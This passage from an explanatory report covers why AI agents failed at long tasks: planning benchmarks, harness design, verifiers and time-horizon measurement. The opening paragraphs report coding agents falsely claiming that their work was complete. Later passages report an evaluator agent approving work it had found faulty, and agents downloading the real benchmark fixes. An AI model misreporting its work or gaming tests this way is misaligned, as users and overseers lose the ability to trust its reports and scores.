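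False reports also turn up in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Smyth et al., 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions between developers and coding agents. In 22.58% of the episodes where the agent departed from what the developer wanted, it reported inaccurately on its own work. In one, a developer asked the agent to check item by item that a feature worked. The agent replied that ten out of ten tasks were complete, but the feature failed when the developer next tried to use it because the database lacked a column.

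Errors in these reports mostly overstate what the agent finished. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, nine of the final reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the logs. So users can trust an agent's report of unfinished work much more than a claim of completion.

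Looping has declined more than the other faults. METR's counts suggest this, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* without the second Claude that had watched earlier models for loops. A harness can also easily detect repeated commands and prompt an agent that stops early to continue. There is less evidence that agents have stopped giving up too soon, and false claims of completion were still common in late 2026.

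A harness can catch a false claim only by checking the work itself, and ordinary tests may not be enough. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The user had asked it to update a contributor's separate copy of the project, but it had uploaded the code to the main repository and left that copy unchanged.

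## Were the models bad at planning?

An agent can remember its goal, keep working and still fail because its plan is bad. Planning means splitting a goal into parts, putting them in a workable order, anticipating what each action will make possible or impossible, and changing course when something goes wrong. The models of 2023 were poor at this, even on small puzzles where they had all the information. The best models of 2026 solve far larger puzzles but often fail when a plan must meet many requirements at once.

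Three toy blocks are enough to show the difficulty. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. You can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. Putting B on C first achieves half the goal, but it leaves A at the bottom of a pile that you would then have to take apart. The right first move is to put C on the table, even though that achieves neither half of the goal.

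### Planning puzzles then and now

Researchers led by Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, tested language models on puzzles like this one, known as Blocksworld. In *PlanBench* (2022), the prompt lists four actions (pick up, put down, stack and unstack), the conditions for each, the starting arrangement and the goal, and the model has to write out the whole plan. A variant called Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic but changes the words, so "pick up" becomes "attack". A conventional planning program would do equally well on both, because it uses only the logic. Language models before late 2024 solved at most a few percent of the disguised puzzles, and none when the words were random.

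OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did much better. According to *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), it solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles, 52.8% of the disguised ones and 37.3% of those with random words. But these puzzles had only three to five blocks and needed at most 16 steps, and o1's accuracy fell quickly on larger ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) also found that the length of o1's reasoning did not correspond to how much searching a puzzle required, so the model was probably not searching systematically.

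In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with a validation program. The models had no tools. The conventional planners used for comparison, including winners of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes per task.

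| | Tasks solved (of 360) | Same tasks, disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random words in four of the eight domains, which might have helped it, but it still solved seven fewer tasks in those four because of the disguise, and seven fewer in the others. The conventional planners still did much better in some domains, and they usually finish within seconds on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of chips.

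*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) reports less favourable results. The four models it tested failed most of the problems, which needed only 2 to 30 actions. They usually failed by choosing an action whose conditions were not met, such as picking up a block with another on top. They seldom checked the state of the world when they could have, and they rarely recognised impossible problems. Elaborate prompting cost up to 20 or 30 times as much without raising average success. Performance depended mainly on the model, so the choice of models may explain much of the disagreement with Corrêa and colleagues.

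Some parts of planning may also improve faster than others. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models 1,040 questions about planning problems and fitted statistical models to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two separate abilities explained the pattern best. One is answering local questions, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is answering questions about the whole problem, such as whether a situation can ever arise, or what must happen on every route to the goal. The best-fitting statistical model multiplies a chance of success for each ability to get the chance of a right answer, so strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other.

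Larger models and longer reasoning improved the local ability but hardly changed the global one. Letting the models record dead ends and unexplored positions in files did not generally help. The largest models in the study had 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models are thought to have, so the global ability may improve at larger scales.

### Travel plans

Travel planning is closer to what people asked of AutoGPT. In *TravelPlanner* (2024), an agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then produces a multi-day itinerary that fits a budget, the traveller's requests and common sense. GPT-4-Turbo produced a fully valid plan for 0.6% of the tasks, and no other model produced any. The agents still struggled when given all the necessary information in advance, so poor searching cannot have been the only problem. Even the best agent was worse at meeting the firm requirements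 than a simple program that picks the best option at each step.

GPT-4 met individual requirements far more often than it met all of them together. If a plan has ten independent requirements and an agent meets each 90% of the time, about 35% of its plans will meet all ten.

Scores on this test have risen a great deal, but much of the gain comes from the harness. Albayaydh and colleagues report success rates of about 10% for stronger reasoning models and about 65% when external programs check the plans. *TriFlow* (2025) reports 91.1% on the test's 180 validation tasks with GPT-4o, using a harness that gathers the facts, drafts a plan and revises it up to eight times. An older model can therefore produce good itineraries if something else keeps track of the requirements.

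Most agents still do badly on harder travel tests. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 agents on 533 requests, each with a solution that people had verified. The best agent, GPT-5.6, produced a fully valid plan for 46.2% of them, and the median agent did so for 6.6%. GPT-5.6 mostly missed the traveller's unstated needs, such as the hotel facilities a disabled traveller would want. It met these in 46.3% of the requests where they applied, and met each other kind of requirement at least 86.7% of the time. Some of these failures may be reasonable guesses that didn't match the test's fixed table of which facilities each kind of traveller needs. Missing unstated needs has little to do with ordering steps or looking ahead. Weaker agents did fail at those, and the worst one planned impossible same-day journeys in 93.8% of cases.

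Success on formal puzzles doesn't reliably carry over to travel planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the conventional planners in Corrêa and colleagues' test, but in *LiveGeo* (2026) it passed only about a fifth of the checks on most aspects of a route. It did better at judging whether a trip was feasible, with 97.1% of its answers correct. *TravelEval* (2026) found only marginal gains from GPT-4o to GPT-5. In *DeepPlanning*, by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), leading agents also struggled with travel and shopping tasks that had overall limits on time and money.

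### Choosing what looks best now

The mistaken move in the three-block puzzle is tempting because it achieves part of the goal at once. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents make this kind of mistake systematically. An agent that reasons one step at a time picks the action that looks best now, which works well enough for a short task but fails when an early choice has delayed consequences.

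To test the idea, they removed most other sources of failure. They used questions whose answers lie a few links away in a network of facts. To find where a film's director was born, for example, an agent would go from the film to the director and from the director to a birthplace. The agent could see every link available to it, and the network always contained a path to the answer. They kept the model fixed and compared four ways of choosing a link:

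- Single step: take the link with the best immediate score.
- Beam search: keep the eight partial paths with the best scores so far.
- Lookahead: simulate a couple of steps beyond each link and compare the totals.
- FLARE, their own method: simulate 16 paths up to three steps deep, have a model judge each path as a whole, and use the judgements to revise the value of the first step. The agent then takes only that step and plans again.

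They also marked some first steps as traps, meaning links that score well immediately but lead away from the answer.

| | Average position of first mistake | Still reached the answer after it | Fell into a trap at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 1.6 | 5.4% | 55.6% |
| Beam search | 2.0 | 11.4% | 71.9% |
| Lookahead | 2.8 | 22.4% | 23.6% |
| FLARE | 3.2 | 29.7% | 17.8% |

Beam search considered more paths but did not prevent the first mistake, because it still ranked them by their scores so far. When Wang, Wu and colleagues forced every method to take a correct first step, the methods performed about equally well, and when they forced the methods into a trap instead, all of them failed. This is good evidence that the early choice caused the later failure. Looking ahead with FLARE did help. In the question set with the lowest scores, it allowed the small model Llama 3.1 8B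 to do about as well as GPT-4o choosing one step at a time (58.1% against 58.2%).

Even with FLARE, agents failed 70% of the time after making a first mistake. As early bad choices became rarer, a larger share of the remaining failures came from looping or stopping too soon.

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent scores action *a* above action *b*, but *a* leads to nothing and *b* leads to a reward of size M, the agent gets nothing, however large M is. An agent that looks ahead can fail in a similar way if the reward lies just beyond the last step it simulates. These are worst cases, and they depend on scores that don't reliably predict the future. An agent whose immediate scores already reflected where each action leads could do well choosing one step at a time.

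The test worlds also suit lookahead unusually well. Most paths were only one to four links long, and the agent knew exactly where each link led and could try paths without consequences. An agent running a shop cannot preview a supplier's reply or take back an email. The models dated from 2024. Because a trap has to score well immediately, a method that chooses by immediate score was bound to fall into many of them. But FLARE also raised an agent's success rate in the household game ALFWorld, from 61.3% to 77.8%.

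### The HORIZON study

If planning was a major cause of stalling, longer tasks should produce more planning failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* with a benchmark called HORIZON. They lengthened tasks that agents could already do, either by inserting necessary steps or by joining several tasks together. The tasks involved websites, operating-system commands, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Agents succeeded in 36.3% of 3,132 runs.

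On the robot tasks, the GPT agent's success rate fell sharply, from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the longer ones. At its original success rate, the agent would have completed the shortest task four times in a row about 74% of the time, so the longer tasks were harder for some reason besides having more parts.

Wang, Bai and colleagues sorted the 1,995 failures into seven categories:

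- Environment: the agent misses or mishandles a change, such as a page that has not loaded.
- Instruction: it misunderstands the request, or the request is unclear.
- Planning error: it chooses the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong action.
- History error accumulation: it builds on an earlier mistake.
- False assumption: it treats a guess as a fact.
- Catastrophic forgetting: it stops following an instruction that it received earlier.
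- Memory limitation: it can no longer see or retrieve information that it needs.

A language model assigned the labels, and people checked a sample of 40 failures. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), two experts scored 0.61 with each other, and the model scored 0.84 with one person. The labels are therefore reasonably consistent, but the sample covers only 2% of the failures, and the model may have matched one person's way of separating the categories.

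Planning errors accounted for a little over half of the failures. They made up 94.9% of failures on robot tasks, 79.3% on databases, 74.9% on websites and 36.7% on operating-system tasks. Memory limitations came second for the GPT agent, at 18.3%, but accounted for only 2.2% of the Claude agent's failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. But their detailed breakdowns are by domain and model, so it is hard to tell how much the mix changes with length.

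These shares cannot cleanly rank the causes because the categories overlap. Wang, Bai and colleagues say that one failure can belong to several categories, but their published shares add up to 100%, as if each failure had a single cause. In two of their examples, an agent reads that a cancelled order came to $365.42, goes to a page of video games, and later returns to the orders. They label one run as accumulated error and explain the other as lost memory. Either could also count as bad planning, since the agent had the answer and did not report it. Accumulated error gets almost no share of the total, although the researchers describe early mistakes spreading through later steps.

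"Planning error" is also a very broad label. It covers single wrong actions and even syntax errors in commands, which many people would call execution errors. On the robot tasks, the agent had to write its whole plan before the arms moved, so almost any failure would look like a planning error. The main text names the models as GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, but appendix captions name the older GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. HORIZON is better evidence that agents break down on longer tasks than that planning is the main reason they do.

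### What reinforcement learning changed

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers used it on earlier chatbots mainly to produce answers that people preferred. With o1 and its successors, they also rewarded correct solutions to multi-step problems. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) describes this as a major advance in planning.

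Such training can give a model some of the benefit of lookahead. If the grader scores only the finished tower in the blocks puzzle, attempts that begin by putting B on C will tend to score worse, and the model will learn to avoid that move. It can then avoid the move without simulating the consequences each time.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 came out about four months apart in 2025, but GPT-4.1 solved 20 tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' test and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training for reasoning is the likely reason, although the two models differ in other ways too. *HiPER* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison because it tests the same model before and after training. A small Qwen model succeeded in 8.3% of ALFWorld games before reinforcement learning and 68.2% afterwards. But it had practised the same kind of chores, so it may have learned more about doing chores in this game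 than about planning in general.

Reinforcement learning seems to improve execution before planning. According to *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single miscalculation can ruin a solution, so models first learn to carry out the basic steps reliably. After that, choosing a good strategy becomes the bottleneck. Higher scores after training therefore don't prove that a model plans better.

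Long tasks are hard to learn from when the only score comes at the end. An agent that gets 95% of its steps right and cannot repair its errors finishes only 0.6% of 100-step tasks, so in a batch of 16 attempts the chance that even one succeeds is about 9%. In the other batches every attempt fails and gets the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. Chen and colleagues found this problem throughout the research on long tasks, and a common response is to score the intermediate steps as well. *Benefits and Pitfalls* provides some theoretical support for one method, Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is in the long run. Rewarding only the outcome biases those estimates, and rewarding the steps removes the bias.

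Wang, Wu and colleagues are more sceptical about reinforcement learning, arguing that it does the planning during training and does not let an agent revise its early choices during a run. But in their ALFWorld comparison, an agent that was trained this way and reasoned before acting succeeded 77.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for FLARE. The comparison is rough because the agents may have used different underlying models, but it gives little reason to think that explicit search is necessary.

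Letting an agent think for longer helps less reliably. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study of ten leading agents in which neither longer reasoning nor more attempts consistently improved results. Extra reasoning stopped helping as the agent's history filled up, and the agents could not reliably identify which of their attempts had succeeded.

### Better plans or better execution?

Researchers can separate planning from execution by grading a plan before anyone acts on it. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with two tests. In the first, the model wrote a complete plan, including every tool it would use. In the second, it was given a partly finished run, with the results so far, and chose the next one to three actions. Another language model judged the answers.

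| | Complete plan correct | Next actions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 66.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% |

GPT-4o could often choose a sensible next action but seldom wrote a complete plan that would work. People had a similar impression of the agents of 2023, which took plausible steps but did not finish the job. GPT-5's complete plans were almost as reliable as its next actions. It left out necessary parts in 2.9% of its plans, compared with 33.5% for GPT-4o, and made logical errors such as a missing prerequisite in 6.3%, compared with 36.4%. Better execution cannot explain the improvement, because nobody carried out the plans in this test.

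Some weaknesses in planning remained. When a task was impossible because information was missing, GPT-5 refused it only 40% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o. When Sun and colleagues added irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones, the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct fell from 77.3% to 55.4%. Its accuracy in choosing the next action fell much less.

Early agents would have struggled even with a good plan. Sinha and colleagues supplied the whole plan in their addition task, and most models still made mistakes within a few turns. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that agents also depart from their own plans. In this study, the model first declares what kind of plan a task needs: a fixed list of steps, one step at a time, a hierarchy of subtasks, or a search among alternatives. A separate program suited to that kind of plan then guides the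 execution. An agent that wrote a plan and then acted step by step as usual succeeded on 48% of ALFWorld tasks, and the new method raised this to 92%. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of the software problems in SWE-bench, the gain was smaller, from 36% to 44%. Choosing the right kind of plan for each task remained unsolved.

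## How much was the fault of the tools and software around the model?

Poor tools held back the early agents, but they probably explain less of the failure than weak models do. In 2024 a better set of tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on 300 software problems from 11% to 18%. By late 2026 the best models solved most such problems with almost any competent set of tools. The tools still matter when they suit a particular model badly, and on very long runs, where something outside the model has to store progress and check the work.

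### AutoGPT's 18 commands

A copy of AutoGPT's prompt and code that choonkeat (2023) posted on GitHub that April has 18 commands for the model to choose from:

- Web: search Google, or browse a page.
- Memory: add, delete or overwrite an entry.
- Files: read, write, add to or delete a file.
- Helpers: start, message, list or delete other agents, which ran on GPT-3.5.
- Code: evaluate it, improve it, write tests for it, or run a Python file.
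- Task complete: shut the program down.

An agent with these commands could find a hotel but had no direct way to book it, because it couldn't click a button, fill in a form or log in to a website. It could have written a Python program to do some of this, but that is much harder than clicking a button. Only one of the four code commands ran the code, while the other three just passed it to a language model.

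Later versions of AutoGPT could also download files, post tweets and, with the user's permission, use the shell, a text interface for controlling a computer. According to the documentation for one of these versions, the agent could run only non-interactive shell commands, so it could not respond when a program paused for input.

The number of commands mattered less than what an agent could do with them. A shell is a single tool, but it gives an agent access to nearly every program on the computer, and some of the best agents of 2026 have no other tool.

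### How a bad error message becomes a loop

When a command failed, AutoGPT put "Error:" in front of Python's own message and added the result to the next prompt. Ecosyste.ms indexes an AutoGPT bug report about an attempt to delete a memory. The agent got back "'>=' not supported between instances of 'str' and 'int'", which means the code had tried to compare text with a number.

The prompt in choonkeat's copy suggests how this happened. Its example of the delete command puts the memory's number in quotation marks, which makes Python treat it as text. A model that followed the example exactly would cause the error. The error message did not mention quotation marks or identify which part of the command was wrong, so a model with no better idea might well send the same command again and get the same message.

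A command that succeeded but returned no useful information could have the same effect. Corin's investment agent kept choosing the command "do_nothing", and the harness returned "No action performed.", so the next prompt was almost identical to the last.

AutoGPT could also lose information from long web pages. If a page was too long, it split the text into chunks, had GPT-3.5 summarise each one, and then summarised the summaries. The model choosing the actions saw only the final summary. If the answer was missing from that summary, the model could not tell whether the page lacked it or a summary had dropped it, so visiting the page again seemed reasonable. Corin's dinner-party agent, which got stuck on an article that did not answer its question, fits this pattern.

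These loops occur only when the harness returns nothing useful and the model repeats itself instead of trying something else, so both are at fault. An explicit error message was sometimes enough for the agents tested by Kinniment and colleagues to recover.

AutoGPT's developers improved some of the error messages. When the model invented a command, the early code returned only "Unknown command" and the command's name. Later code referred the model to the list of valid commands and accepted a few commonly invented names, such as "search" for "google". Invented command names are still one of seven standard kinds of tool error, along with wrong, missing and repeated calls, in a classification that Albayaydh and colleagues describe.

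### Who checks the work?

AutoGPT prompted the model to give a reason when it declared a task complete. The code ignored the reason and shut down without checking anything, so only the agent itself assessed its work.

A verifier is anything that checks quickly and reliably whether an agent's work is right, such as a test suite or a proof checker. It exposes mistakes while the agent still has time to fix them. Without one, the agent may build on a mistake for the rest of the run.

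Agents are poor substitutes for a verifier. Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic, in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), found that agents confidently praised their own work even when it was plainly mediocre. Having a separate Claude evaluator judge the work helped, but in early runs it found real faults and then talked itself into approving the work anyway. Rajasekaran had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times. Even so, making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making an agent critical of its own work.

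Tests seem to help in ordinary software work too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open-weight models on 642 tasks in three harnesses. Agents that tested their code after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task, with the harness, programming language and length of run held constant. The tests may not have caused all of that difference, because an agent that makes no progress may never have anything worth testing. The median failed run generated 1.6 to 2 times as much text as the median successful one, so these agents usually failed after working longer, not after giving up early.

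The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, from March 2026, shows how much a simple loop can do with a good score to guide it. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes and measures how well the trained model predicts text it has not seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another. The loop is no more elaborate than AutoGPT's, but the task is narrow and every change is tested against the score. A bad change wastes five minutes, and later steps don't build on it. Still, a change that improves a small model's score in a short run may not help a large model.

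### The same model in different harnesses

The classic experiment on tools is *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which gave GPT-4 Turbo 300 problems from SWE-bench. The model solved 11% of them with an ordinary shell and 18% with SWE-agent, a set of commands designed for language models.

SWE-agent displayed files 100 lines at a time. If a search had more than 50 results, it asked for a narrower search instead of printing them all. After each edit it displayed the changed code, and it rejected edits that contained certain errors, such as broken syntax, with an explanation. If a command ran correctly but produced no output, the harness said so. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues then changed one part at a time:

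| Version of SWE-agent | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 18.0% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| Full history in the prompt, not just the last five results | 15.0% |
| Whole files instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |

Showing search results one at a time was worse than having no search commands. Agents tended to go through every result, which could use up their budget or context window. More tools are therefore not always better. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case at the software company Vercel, where cutting an agent's tools from 15 to two raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

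Newer models can also do much better in one harness than in another. Zhang, Xu and colleagues collected several examples from public leaderboards. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) has figures for the older GPT-4o on software problems. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o on 15 customer-service tasks for an online shop, and *PolyWorkBench* (2026) tested long office tasks in several languages.

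| Model and test | Lower score | Higher score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, software problems | 23.2% | 38.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| GPT-4o, customer service | 40.0% | 66.7% | *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, small set from SWE-bench Verified | 34% | 68% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% | 55.4% | Zhang and colleagues |
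| Claude Opus 4.8, office tasks | 69.8% | 92.3% | *PolyWorkBench* |

*Mingbird* (2026) also mentions a comparison on GAIA in which the harness moved a model's score by up to 28 points.

Some of these gaps are less impressive than they look. On the customer-service test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.3% in one run and 86.7% in an identical repeat. The test has only 15 tasks, so the two runs differed by two tasks, compared with GPT-4o's gap of four between harnesses. A harness may also score badly just because it was poorly connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

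### Different models in the same harness

Changing the model usually makes a bigger difference than changing the software around it, at least when the models are a generation or more apart. In AutoGPT, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 raised success on household chores from 7.5% to 48.5%. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that a version of SWE-agent scored 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with Claude Opus 4. A simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

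Liu and Han compared both kinds of change directly, and repeated runs to see how much the results varied by chance. They tested seven models in three harnesses that programmers actually use: Anthropic's Claude Code, the open-source OpenCode, and mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a shell. These are the results for four of the models on 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, with one number for each run:

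| Problems solved (of 45) | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 38 | 36, 37 and 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21 and 20 | 27 and 27 | 24 and 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 26 and 24 | 21 and 24 | 23 and 24 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15 and 13 | 11 and 11 | 11 and 10 |

Repeating a run unchanged typically altered the outcome on 13% of the problems. Changing the harness also altered it on 13%, and changing the model altered it on 26%. On a larger set of easier problems, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of only 0.2 points across four models, although Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions took up about twenty times as many tokens as mini-SWE-agent's.

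The harness mattered for some models. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. When a reply hit the length limit, OpenCode did not ask the model to continue. This ended 34 attempts, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, though the improvement could have been due to chance. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much to run in the most expensive harness as in the cheapest, with no detectable gain in problems solved.

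Strong models now depend less on any one tool. When Liu and Han removed the file-editing tools from Claude Code, Claude Opus 5's score on the 45 problems changed by at most one problem. Removing the shell instead made just as little difference. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo solved over two fifths fewer problems without SWE-agent's edit command. The problems and the remaining tools were different, but Opus 5 could evidently work around the loss of its editing tools much better than the older model could.

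Liu and Han also found that a tool can make an agent look better than it is. In early runs with internet access, DeepSeek and Qwen agents downloaded the real fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han threw those runs out and repeated the test offline.

### A harness for runs that last for hours

Most of the problems in these comparisons fit in one session. For longer projects, Anthropic published a design in November 2025 that spreads the work over many sessions. ericfode, in *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, summarises three failures the design was meant to prevent. Agents tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway. In later sessions, they found some work already done and declared the project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them properly.

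panqiwei, in *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, sets out the procedure:

1. An initialiser agent runs once. It writes a script that starts the software, a progress file and a list of more than 200 features, and saves everything in Git, a system that keeps every earlier version of the files.
2. A coding agent starts a new session with an empty history and reads the progress file and the Git record.
3. It chooses one feature from the list and builds it.
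4. It tests the feature by operating the program in a web browser.
5. It saves the code in Git and marks the feature as passing. The next session starts again from step 2.

The coding agent may change only the mark that shows whether a feature on the list passes. It therefore can't make the project easier by rewriting the list, although it could still mark a feature wrongly.

Rajasekaran's harness from March 2026 divided the work among three agents. A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator built the features in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the running program as a user would. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed in writing on what would count as finished. If the result fell below any of the evaluator's thresholds, the stage failed and the generator got a list of faults.

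Rajasekaran tested the harness by asking it for a program for making simple video games. The planner specified 16 features in ten stages, and one stage had 27 test criteria. The finished program was unpolished, but its games were playable. Claude Opus 4.5 working alone produced a program that looked reasonable at first, but its games did not respond to the controls. The harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent. Each setup was run only once, and the person who built the harness judged the results, so the comparison illustrates the method but is weak evidence of how much it helps.

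Some parts of the harness soon became unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early when it seemed to be running out of context, so the older design kept starting fresh sessions. Opus 4.5 mostly stopped doing this, so Rajasekaran ran it in one continuous session with compaction. With Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran also removed the division into stages, and the evaluator checked the work only at the end. This simpler harness built a music-production program in a four-hour run that cost $124. The evaluator still caught serious omissions, including a recording button that did not record.

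Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve. But removing parts of a harness can make results worse, as happened when Rajasekaran first tried it and cut too much at once.

The largest example so far comes from mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. According to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026), the agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project. Moving to Prove2Me, a specialised platform, solved this. It kept a shared map of which statements depended on which, and agents could request unproved pieces that were ready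 to work on.

Two months later, Martin and colleagues repeated the proof without Prove2Me or a researcher directing the work. One lead agent divided the job among 999 helpers, each on its own virtual machine. The agents used an ordinary database to claim tasks and share notes, and Git to combine their work, while Lean checked the proofs. They finished in 28.7 hours, with a third as many output tokens as the first proof. But this run also had a newer model, a list of 59 intermediate statements to prove, and 47 results from the first proof, so it is hard to tell how much any one change contributed.

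### Model or harness?

Many engineers give the harness most of the credit. Osmani's *Agent Harness Engineering* argues from experience that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues make a more careful case, limited to long tasks and models of similar ability. They argue that a model receives only what the harness puts in the prompt, and can correct a mistake only if the harness returns some sign of it. A better model may make fewer mistakes, but it still depends on the harness for this information.

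One study ran three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The weakest harness had no retries, no checks on the work and no way to shorten the history, while the strongest had all three. Switching harnesses changed a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with only 2.5 to 5 points for switching models within one harness.

Liu and Han seem to contradict this, but the two studies compared different things. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a coding leaderboard and deliberately made one harness poor. Liu and Han chose three finished products and models that ranged from weak to excellent. These choices make the harness look important in the first study and the model look important in the second. Neither study shows how much each would matter with other models and harnesses.

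Zhang, Xu and colleagues also point out that the ranking of their models changed from one harness to another. Some of those changes could easily be luck. In the weakest harness, GLM-5.1 beat Kimi K2.6 by half a percentage point, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

Even perfect measurements might not separate the model's contribution from the harness's, because a harness can help one model and hurt another. In Liu and Han's results, HY4-Preview solved an average of 4.5 more problems than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in mini-SWE-agent, and 4.5 fewer in OpenCode. The models are equal when averaged over those two harnesses, so the gap in each comes from the combination of model and harness. Training may strengthen such effects. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness lost up to 29 points when moved to another.

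The two sides also disagree about whether better models will make harnesses unimportant. Zhang, Xu and colleagues think they won't, because developers have redesigned their harnesses as models improved rather than abandoning them. Rajasekaran partly agrees, and expects new models to make some parts of a harness unnecessary while making more ambitious harnesses worthwhile. Liu and Han, however, cite a study of 35 successive releases of one harness, which nearly doubled its token use without significantly improving the same model's score.

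Chen and colleagues say that the harness often limits the length of task an agent can complete, but they also list separating the model's contribution from the harness's among the field's main unsolved measurement problems. Separating the two for the agents of 2023 would require testing old and new models, each in old and new harnesses, on the same long tasks. Nobody seems to have published such a test. The nearest substitute is to compare old and new models that were each given a plain shell. GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of its problems that way in 2024. Claude Opus 5.5, using the plain shell in mini-SWE-agent, solved 93% of 391 problems and 37 of the 45 hardest. The problems and the instructions around the shell differed, but no change of harness in these studies affected results nearly as much.

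## How long a task can agents finish now?

The best agents of late 2026 succeed about half the time on software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working week. In spring 2023, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person three or four minutes. Both figures are based on METR's tests, which use self-contained tasks that a program can score. The recent figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but every reanalysis so far has shown rapid growth. Teams of agents have also completed mathematical projects far larger than a week's work, although they had a proof written by humans to follow and a computer to check each step.

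### How METR measures a time horizon

METR works out an agent's time horizon in four stages:

1. It times people on each task. They are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so one very slow attempt counts for less than it would in an ordinary average. Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, not two and a half.
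2. It tries the model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a suitable harness and fixes any faults that have nothing to do with the model's ability.
3. It runs the agent six times on each task in the main set, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and people review any run in which the agent may have tricked the scoring program.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

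The curve is a logistic one. If *p* is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, then

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

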